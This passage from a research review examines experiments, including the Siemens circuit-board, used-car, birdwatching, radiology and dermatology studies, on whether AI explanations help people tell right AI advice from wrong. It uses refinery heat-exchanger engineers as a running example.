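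A heat balance would expose the error, but no test on the model can show whether the engineer would do one. Even an accurate account of a model may not be understood by the person who needs it. Kim and colleagues built a classifier knowing roughly what information it relied on, and found that heatmaps failed to convey this to people. Testing whether an explanation helps engineers reject bad advice requires giving them bad advice and observing what they do.

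## Experiments with people who are not specialists

Most experiments that test how people respond to bad advice recruit members of the public online, because specialists are scarce and busy. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, chose bird identification partly because birdwatchers of varying skill are easier to find than radiologists with time to take part. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, paid 240 people £2.50 each to judge the asking prices of used cars, collecting 3,840 decisions for £600. They excluded professional dealers because dealers might have done so well that no difference between the groups would show.

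With this many participants, researchers can randomly choose who sees an explanation, so any difference between the groups comes from the explanation or from chance. They also know the right answers and control how often the AI is wrong, which would be hard to do with live recommendations at a refinery. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reveals the AI's help in stages, to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation within the same decision.

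*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without the AI, and nearly twice as confident. This design measures over-reliance well, but it can't measure whether people can tell good advice from bad, because a participant who rejected all advice would appear to judge it perfectly.

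### More acceptance, little more discrimination

Early studies seemed to show that explanations help people and AI make better decisions together. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these gains had appeared only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the team. People can then improve by accepting more of the AI's recommendations. They therefore tested an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

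Pooled results are no more encouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. These averages can hide an explanation that works well on a few tasks, so they are better evidence about explanations in general than about any one design.

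The used-car study shows how an explanation can improve decisions without improving judgement. Each participant saw 16 listings from a German website, with photographs, specifications and a price, and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right for 75 per cent of the cars, according to three automotive experts. All participants saw the model's overall verdict, and some also saw the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of all participants saw written explanations.

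| Participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Made the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate verdicts. The combined effect was barely statistically significant, and only in a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not harm. The gain came from people accepting right advice more often, 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference small enough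 to be chance.

This improved their results because the AI was usually right. If $a$ is the share of right advice that people accept and $r$ is the share of wrong advice that they reject, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.75a + 0.25r.$$

With the fullest display, people accepted right advice ($a$) 9.6 points more often than with the simplest, and rejected wrong advice ($r$) 8.4 points less often. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, accuracy rose by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, accuracy would have fallen by 3.9 points. People hardly got better at telling right advice from wrong, since they accepted right advice 11.6 points more often than wrong advice with the simplest display and 12.8 points more often with the fullest.

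All four groups would have scored higher, at 75 per cent, by accepting every recommendation. It is unknown whether the advice helped them, because nobody judged the cars without it.

When the two verdicts agreed, seeing them separately made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. This matters for any system that combines several sources. In this experiment, agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes.

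*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were best at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. LLM-written explanations made them rely on the AI more, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed. People who received the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, so a longer decision time is not a reliable sign that someone is checking the prediction.

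SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post about the research that shows people the AI's help in stages, reports that people caught 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5 per cent after seeing only a confidence score. The researchers called this a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of their paper. In August 2026 they revised it and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The gap may be real, but these numbers alone don't justify replacing explanations with confidence scores.

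### Written reasons to reject

The used-car buyers were paid a small fee to make decisions with invented stakes. A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovation, tested similar advice in a real screening process. According to *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, whom the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes as non-experts. They screened 48 proposals for improving health equity. Some worked without AI, some received a pass-or-fail recommendation on each proposal from the language model GPT-4, and some received the recommendation with a written rationale.

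According to the consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, recommendations without a rationale brought the evaluators' decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts, and adding the rationale removed this gain. Evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 per cent of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54 per cent among those who never saw its recommendations. The rationales mainly affected decisions when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators then passed fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, but they also turned down substantially more that the panel wanted to advance.

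An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that both groups with AI outperformed the people working alone, so whether the gain was lost may depend on how the researchers scored the decisions. They also compared the decisions with the opinion of four people, since nobody could know which proposals would succeed. The shift towards rejection is still a useful warning. If monitoring software gave a well-worded reason to leave an exchanger in service, an engineer might postpone a worthwhile clean, and an overall accuracy figure could hide this if she also avoided some needless cleans.

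### Making checks cheaper

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make checking worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The theory is that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and a highlighted path is quick to check.

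The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. In some conditions, explanations reduced over-reliance. People who accept bad advice may therefore be making a reasonable choice about how much effort to put in, rather than showing a fixed human weakness. However, a maze is an unusually favourable test of this theory, because everything a person needs to check the answer is on the screen.

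In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, financial rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones led participants to seek and follow the AI's advice less, answer more accurately and decline to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people without the AI. Since the advice was always wrong, these results can't show whether the payments made people better at telling good advice from bad or just warier of all advice. The used-car buyers earned the same fee however they answered, so they had little reason to make an effort, and that study may understate what explanations could do for people who care about the result.

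Cited sources can make a language model's answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. This pattern is rare in these experiments, and it is what one would expect if people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unreliable sources and broken links presumably wouldn't help. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, according to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. These explanations also led people to rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions.

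People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. An engineer might similarly distrust a rationale that reported a rise in $U$ in one sentence and worsening heat transfer in the next. But a model that learned to write consistent explanations would remove this warning sign without necessarily becoming more accurate.

These experiments often don't show whether people checked anything. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it and relying on it. Almost all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured suspicion or checking directly. If people accept fewer wrong answers when sources are present, they may have read the sources or become suspicious when an answer had none. Recording which links they opened would help distinguish between these explanations.

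### Explaining where a system fails

People may also use an AI system's advice better if they know its weaknesses before they start. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, which reports two experiments, the second with higher task demands. In a dynamic control task, the situation keeps changing while the operator works, as it does in an industrial plant. Instructions explaining a specific weakness of the AI improved how well participants and the AI performed together.

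At the refinery, the equivalent might be the note that the software has no data on the bypass valve. The engineer would only need to read it once, and it could help her judge every later recommendation.

Specific information of this kind seems to work better than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people in three domains detect its errors and rely on it appropriately. A general warning gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so it can make them less likely to accept any answer but can't do much to help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

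In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an imperfect aid to keep ships from colliding in a simplified simulation. Telling them in advance which features of the situation the aid considered made them follow it more often and perform better. As in the used-car experiment, following a good aid more often would improve performance even if people were no better at noticing its mistakes.

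### Wrong reasons for right advice

The experiments so far have mostly varied whether people saw an explanation. When correct advice comes with a wrong explanation, people may reject the advice, as Fok and Weld warn, or accept both and learn something false.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, first alone, then in one of four groups, and finally alone again. In the second stage, forty people had no AI, forty received an AI's advice by itself, forty received it with a correct explanation, and forty received it with a false one. The advice was always right. The false explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style, so nobody could detect the error just by looking at the building.

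| Help received | Right answers with the help | Right answers alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with a false explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While the AI was helping them, people given false explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones. The AI's advice was always right, so each of their mistakes was a case of under-reliance. But people given no explanation made almost as many mistakes, so the evidence that correct explanations help is about as good as the evidence that false ones harm.

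The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When people worked alone again, those who had seen false explanations scored 63.3 per cent and those who had seen correct ones scored 72.5 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The false-explanation group also did about as well as people who had received only the advice. However, when asked to describe the three styles in their own words, they scored 54.6 per cent for correctness, significantly below that group's 62.4 per cent.

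So people could still learn to recognise the buildings while picking up false ideas about what distinguished them. This might matter more in a plant than it did in the experiment. A trainee who reads the false claim that fouling makes the crude leave an exchanger hotter may still accept the recommendation to clean it, and the cleaning may work. But the next time fouling makes the crude leave cooler, the trainee will have a reason to dismiss the correct diagnosis.

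Morrison and colleagues asked 136 people to identify twelve birds from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about half of the birds. Each recommendation came with either a written description or three similar photographs. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the AI had named the wrong species. They classed 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts based on a short test.

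The photographs misled even the experts. When the AI contradicted experts who had started with the right answer, they kept their answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's species, but only 29 per cent of the time if all three did. Three photographs of the same wrong species were evidently persuasive, though they showed only that the AI's examples agreed with its answer. Mismatched photographs could even reveal the correct species, as when the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler and then displayed three Tennessee warblers.

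Mismatched photographs mainly made non-experts less likely to benefit from good advice. Non-experts identified 49.3 per cent of the birds correctly when the photographs matched the AI's answer and 36.7 per cent when the photographs did not. The written descriptions had a smaller effect on both groups. Experts kept their right answers about as often whether the description was correct or not, perhaps because a description such as "a yellow belly and a grey head" is less striking than a picture.

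### What does not carry over to experts

An architectural historian would have recognised many of the false explanations in *Don't Be Fooled* because she would know which style each feature belongs to. Most of the participants had only the short descriptions that Spitzer and colleagues supplied. The results therefore show how false explanations affect people who have little knowledge to check them against, but they don't show how often a heat-transfer engineer would notice a false mechanism.

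Even a modest amount of knowledge seems to help. In the used-car study, participants who knew more about cars rejected wrong advice more often, although none of them was a professional. Among the birdwatchers, experts were more likely than non-experts to keep their right answers when the AI gave wrong advice. With written descriptions, the experts' accuracy rose from about 48 to 57 per cent, which counts as complementary performance because it was also better than the AI's 50 per cent. The non-experts gained far more, improving from about 6 to 46 per cent, but never surpassed the AI.

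The value of an explanation that simply raises acceptance depends on how well people do without the AI. A person who can identify almost no birds has little to lose by accepting every suggestion. But an engineer who diagnoses a certain exchanger better than the software does would make more mistakes if a fluent rationale led her to defer to the software. The same rise in acceptance that produced modest gains in the used-car study could therefore produce losses among specialists.

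Experts may also reject good advice more often than non-experts do. When their first identification was wrong and the AI's was right, the expert birdwatchers switched to the right answer less often than the non-experts did. Experiments with the public may therefore overestimate how readily specialists accept bad advice and underestimate how often they reject good advice, particularly when the explanation contradicts something they believe.

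The used-car buyers also never found out which of their decisions were right, so they had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. By contrast, an engineer who accepts a recommendation to clean an exchanger will see inside it when the crew opens it. If the tubes are already clean, she learns something the explanations didn't tell her, which is that the software can recommend unnecessary cleaning.

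## Experiments with factory inspectors, security analysts and shift planners

Someone who has inspected circuit boards for 14 years can check an explanation against far more knowledge than the used-car buyers could. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help such people do their own jobs, running one experiment with workers at a Siemens electronics factory and another with radiologists.

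### Circuit boards at Siemens

In the summer of 2021, all available workers on one shift at the factory in Zug, Switzerland, judged photographs of circuit boards. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Beside each photograph, the worker saw a reference image of a faultless board, as is normal at Siemens, and an AI's quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

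Senoner and colleagues divided the workers at random into two groups. Both saw the same scores, and one also saw a heatmap of where on the board the AI suspected a defect. Of the 56 people who took part, 48 remained after exclusions, 22 without heatmaps and 26 with them, and they made 9,600 judgements. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faultless and defective boards:

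$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faultless boards approved}}{172} + \frac{\text{defective boards rejected}}{28}\right).$$

Someone who approved every board would be right 86 per cent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
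| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. Workers with heatmaps were also better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, following the correct ones more often and overruling the wrong ones more often. Explanations had hardly improved this ability in the used-car buyers.

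Most of the gain came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions. The AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, passing two defective ones and flagging three faultless ones. The average worker overruled 4.3 of these five predictions without heatmaps and 4.8 with them. Of the 195 correct predictions, the average worker overruled about 13 without heatmaps and 3 with them. The figure of 96.9 per cent is based on photographs of only five boards, and workers might have found five different mistakes harder to spot.

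Workers who saw no heatmaps would have done better by following the AI's score every time. On average, each approved about five defective boards, at least four of which the AI had flagged. A low score evidently didn't convince them that a board was defective. They may have found nothing wrong and assumed that the AI was mistaken, whereas a heatmap would have shown them which component to check again.

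Of the 26 workers who saw heatmaps, 19 did better than the AI alone. This may not be complementary performance, because no group of factory workers inspected the boards without AI, and some of the 19 might have done just as well unaided.

The two groups worked at about the same speed, but this comparison excludes six people who ran out of time. Senoner and colleagues report in their supplement that five of the six were in the group without heatmaps, so heatmaps may have helped the slowest workers finish. Excluding these people doesn't explain the main result, since the gain was 8.1 points with all 56 people included. Siemens helped design the task and funded one of the researchers, but the researchers report that it had no control over the analysis.

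### Why the heatmap worked as evidence

The Siemens AI learned from 200 other photographs, all of faultless boards. It scored each new board on its similarity to them, and the heatmap coloured the areas that differed most. A bright patch therefore marked a part that looked different from the same part of a good board, and the worker could check the difference against the reference image in a second or two. The board was defective if a component was the wrong way round, but the worker could approve it if the only difference was dust or a change in the light.

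The heatmap is close to one of Fok and Weld's certificates, but only for showing that a board is defective, which a visible fault proves. The AI may have overlooked something, so a heatmap with no bright patch doesn't prove that a board is faultless.

Domain knowledge does not seem to have been essential for benefiting from heatmaps, although Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help because experts can compare them with what they know. They repeated the experiment with people recruited online, 288 of whom worked with the AI. Heatmaps raised these participants' balanced accuracy from 81.4 to 87.6 per cent, almost as large a gain as in the factory, and the share of wrong predictions they overruled from 65.8 to 79.1 per cent. Much of the benefit evidently came from comparing two pictures. The factory workers' experience still mattered, because they did better than the online participants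 with or without heatmaps.

A heatmap can also do harm if it marks the wrong place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory and tracked where people looked. Highlights helped when they marked the fault, but when they marked an intact area instead of the fault, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould, looked at the fault less often and did worse. The same could happen at Siemens if the AI's heatmaps became less accurate, for example after a change of camera.

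### The same format on chest X-rays

In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.5 years' experience, each examined 50 chest X-rays online and decided whether each one showed a lung lesion, such as a small nodule that might be cancer. Seven of the X-rays did. All the radiologists saw an AI's score, and about half also saw a heatmap. The AI was again wrong about five images, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms.

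| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

Heatmaps improved radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points by reducing false alarms from about 14 to 10 among the 43 X-rays without lesions. They didn't help radiologists find more lesions. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists err on the side of caution because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary CT scan. The experiment may have made them more cautious than usual, since one X-ray in seven showed a lesion. In practice, only about one chest X-ray in 500 shows a nodule, and a radiologist could hardly flag a quarter of the rest, so there may be less room to reduce false alarms in a hospital.

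Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, much as the used-car buyers did with written explanations. The radiologists were hardly better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, accepting right ones 30.1 percentage points more often than wrong ones without heatmaps and 32.9 points more often with them. For the factory workers, this gap rose from 79.9 to 95.5 points.

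The fall in overruling amounts to about a third of an X-ray per person, and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it, so it is not firm evidence that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching mistakes. But there is no sign of the improvement the researchers had predicted.

A radiologist has no reference image to compare with a heatmap. Every faultless board of a given type looks the same, as Senoner and colleagues point out, but healthy chests can look very different. The X-ray heatmaps also had a different meaning because the researchers made them with Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method. A bright patch meant only that the area had influenced the AI, not that it was abnormal.

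These heatmaps often mark the wrong place, too. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested Grad-CAM on the same collection of X-rays, using the same type of network but training it themselves. The brightest point fell on the abnormality in 57.5 per cent of cases, while radiologists asked to mark the abnormality hit it in 88.8 per cent. Lung lesions may be especially difficult. In *SHAMSUL* (2023), a comparison of heatmap methods on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM's average overlap with the experts' outlines was zero for lung lesions, its worst result for any condition.

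A plausible heatmap also did not mean that the AI was right. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this distinguished the network's correct findings from its false alarms. On the collection used in the radiologists' experiment, the AUROC was 0.487, no better than chance. The network's confidence did somewhat better, at 0.607. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist can judge a heatmap in more detail. But even when the heatmap marks a real shadow, the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a lesion, which may require a CT scan.

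### Malicious domains

A security analyst deciding whether to block an internet domain has a harder decision than the radiologist. Allowing a malicious domain may lead visitors to lose their passwords or infect their computers, while blocking a harmless one may interrupt somebody's work. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, gave this task to 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity, some with explanations of the AI's advice and some without.

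The explanations did not improve performance. They didn't make the task feel more demanding, but people who saw them reported lower trust in the AI. Participants' comments suggested that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's boundary between safe and malicious domains could make them less confident in the AI.

Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, because some people may have trusted the AI too much. But if the explanations had shown them which advice to doubt, their performance should also have improved. They seem either to have become warier of the AI in general or to have kept using it in much the same way while trusting it less.

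An expert here could disagree with an explanation without being able to tell whether the recommendation is right. Suppose the AI recommends blocking a domain because its owner registered it three days ago. The analyst can confirm the date, but plenty of harmless sites are also new, so she still doesn't know whether the domain is malicious. To find out, she might need to examine the site's code or check whether any infected computers have contacted it.

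The form of an explanation may matter. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared ways of presenting explanations to security analysts and found that style affected their accuracy, their workload and how well their trust matched the system. Its recommendations include showing evidence against the AI's conclusion, such as a warning that gives an 80 per cent likelihood of a threat but adds that the intruder has not moved between machines. Like listing the evidence for and against rival causes of a warm outlet, this gives the analyst something to weigh and perhaps look up. These results don't contradict those of Roch and colleagues, since one style can work better than another even if explanations on average add nothing.

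### Shift plans

Managers who plan nurses' shifts must follow rules on working hours, cover absences and guess several weeks ahead how many patients will need care. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built software that forecasts demand and suggests changes to a plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift has too many staff. They tested it with 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses at a hospital.

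Each participant reviewed six suggestions with explanations and six without, in random order. The explanations were short phrases, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and were faithful to how the software chose its suggestions. The software searches for changes that reduce a penalty for poor staffing and broken rules, and each explanation gives the part of the penalty that the change would reduce most.

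The explanations made almost no difference to how many suggestions participants accepted, with an average of 4.50 out of six with explanations and 4.44 without. Participants were equally confident in both cases. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also can't show whether participants decided well, because Rollwagen and colleagues didn't measure whether they were right to accept the suggestions.

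Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent, while the share spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. For example, a planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" may feel no need to count the nurses on that shift.

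Reading the extra text seems to have replaced some of the time participants spent looking at the plan. On average, they looked at the screen's main areas for about 162 seconds in both conditions, but their time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds. The change in shares alone could not show this, because the plan's share would also fall if people simply took extra time to read. However, viewing times varied greatly from person to person, and Rollwagen and colleagues do not consider the change in seconds reliable. Looking at a plan also does not prove that someone is checking it.

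If the effect is real, it could be a problem even when every explanation is true. The software's penalty covers forecast demand, absences and working-time rules, but not everything a ward manager considers, such as a promise to let a particular nurse work that weekend. A manager who spends longer on the plan is more likely to notice such considerations. Participants who were more confident in their decisions also accepted fewer suggestions, perhaps because they knew of such considerations, although the study can't establish that.

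The same participants had trouble with error ranges. Some versions of the forecast had a shaded band around the line and a button explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. When Rollwagen and colleagues asked on which days the demand forecast was least uncertain, the average F1 score with the band and button was 0.38, compared with 0.94 for the question of which days needed action. The band also lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, without significantly changing how well they answered the other questions. Engineers may be more used to reading error ranges, but designers should test whether engineers interpret them correctly.

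### When the expert can see the answer

The results of these experiments differ widely, and much of the difference depends on whether experts can see if the advice is right once they know from the explanation where to look.

| Task | What the expert can see there | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults on circuit boards | The fault itself, beside a picture of a good board | More right advice followed and more wrong advice overruled |
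| Finding lesions on X-rays | A shadow that may or may not be a lesion | More right advice followed, but no sign of better overruling |
| Blocking malicious domains | Possibly a fact about the domain, but rarely proof of its purpose | No gain in performance, and lower trust |
| Changing a shift plan | The number of staff, but not future demand | No change in acceptance, and perhaps less checking |

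The pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory about verifiable explanations, but the four experiments also differed in many other ways. For example, the Siemens AI was more accurate than the X-ray AI, and its heatmaps were probably better placed. A more direct test would be to repeat the Siemens experiment without the reference image. If the theory is right, the heatmaps should help less. Researchers could also give radiologists an earlier X-ray of the same patient as a rough reference image and see whether heatmaps become more useful.

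None of these experiments asked an engineer to diagnose a machine. The Siemens workers inspected photographs, and although some were quality engineers, the main results don't separate them from the other workers. Senoner and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2024 and listed no earlier experiment that had isolated the effect of explanations on specialists of any kind doing their real work. There is therefore very little randomised evidence on whether explanations would help a plant's engineers.

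Some of the refinery engineer's decisions are like inspecting a circuit board. If the software indicates that a bypass valve may be open, she can go and look at it. If a crew has opened an exchanger, she can compare a photograph of its tubes with one of clean tubes. While the exchanger is running, though, the nearest thing to a reference image is the temperature at which a clean exchanger would run. Unlike a picture of a good board, that temperature changes whenever the flows do.

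## Experiments with physicians

Most experiments on how experts use AI advice involve physicians, partly because these experiments are easier to run in medicine. Hospitals keep large archives of images, and a biopsy has often confirmed what an image shows. A physician can judge a scan online in a few minutes, and many physicians have similar training, so researchers can give the same cases to a hundred of them. At a refinery, by contrast, only a few engineers may know the exchangers well, and nobody can be sure of an exchanger's condition until it is opened. Even so, physicians can be hard to recruit. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found only eight radiologists for *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, through a conference and personal contacts.

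Physicians and engineers both infer a hidden condition from indirect signs. In both fields, several causes can produce the same sign, and acting on a wrong diagnosis can do harm. But in the experiments, the physician usually sees only an image, perhaps with a paragraph of history, and can't check the advice by examining the patient or ordering another test. With a photograph of a rash, she has no equivalent of the engineer's check that the heat lost by the oil equals the heat gained by the water. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much bad advice an engineer could catch with live readings. They are probably a better guide to how well an engineer judges recommendations at a glance.

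### Lay people and moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest of these experiments, with 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Each lay person classified 12 photographs as showing either a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI diagnosed ten of the 12 correctly.

All participants saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence in that diagnosis. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw a heatmap, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Half of the participants judged each photograph on their own before seeing the AI's diagnosis, and the other half saw the diagnosis from the start.

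| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. As in the used-car study, this was a net gain only because the AI was usually right, and the written reasons would have done harm overall if it had been right less than about 58 per cent of the time. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was (p = 0.032).

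Nearly all of the overall improvement came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11 points, compared with half a point on melanomas. The AI therefore mostly reduced false alarms, as the heatmaps did for the radiologists studied by Senoner and colleagues.

A separate classifier chose between mole and melanoma, and the researchers then gave GPT-4V the classifier's answer and asked it to explain why. GPT-4V therefore justified wrong answers as readily as right ones. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented such signs in its explanations and more often cited ones that were faint or ambiguous.

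That sentence about asymmetry partly works as a domain-grounded explanation because it names a feature that dermatologists use and anyone can look for. But harmless moles can be lopsided too, and the explanation includes no evidence against that possibility. A layperson may find the asymmetry and become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Physicians with little to lose

The physicians had a harder task. They typed in as many as three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a lymphoma of the skin. Xu and colleagues chose the images so that the AI was right about four times in five. With its help, the physicians' first choice was right in about 33 per cent of cases, up from 11.5 per cent. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

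Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise made them resilient to the AI's mistakes. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), an MIT News article, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, "so a bad explanation gets caught".

This may be true, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The physicians started at 11.5 per cent accuracy, so bad advice could not lower it much. Each of them also saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. If they did about as well on those as on the rest, they would have averaged about a quarter of a right answer on them without the AI. The lay people started at 69.7 per cent, so bad advice could lower their accuracy far more.

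Accuracy also doesn't capture cases where a physician exchanges one wrong diagnosis for another. Suppose a patient has eczema, and a physician who would have guessed ringworm sees that the AI has diagnosed Lyme disease and types that instead. She is wrong either way, so her accuracy doesn't change, although she has accepted wrong advice. A better measure of over-reliance would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever they had thought before.

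The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. They put the right diagnosis first in about a third of cases, although the AI had it right in about four-fifths. They included it among their three choices in about 60 per cent, so many of them may have listed the AI's suggestion without quite believing it. Such general caution would protect them from wrong advice, but it would also make them reject right advice, and they could exercise it without being able to tell the two apart.

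Physicians gained most from seeing the AI's diagnosis alone, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, and least from seeing it with written reasons, which raised it by 17.7. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the AI's prediction, but in the preprint the difference between these two gains could easily be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the diagnosis alone to 4.4 in favour of written reasons. (The main text gives a p-value of 0.268 and a supplementary table gives 0.205, which fits the interval better.) With only about 38 physicians in each group, a modest difference in either direction could easily go undetected. The result is no evidence that written reasons helped physicians more than the diagnosis alone, but it's too uncertain to justify removing them.

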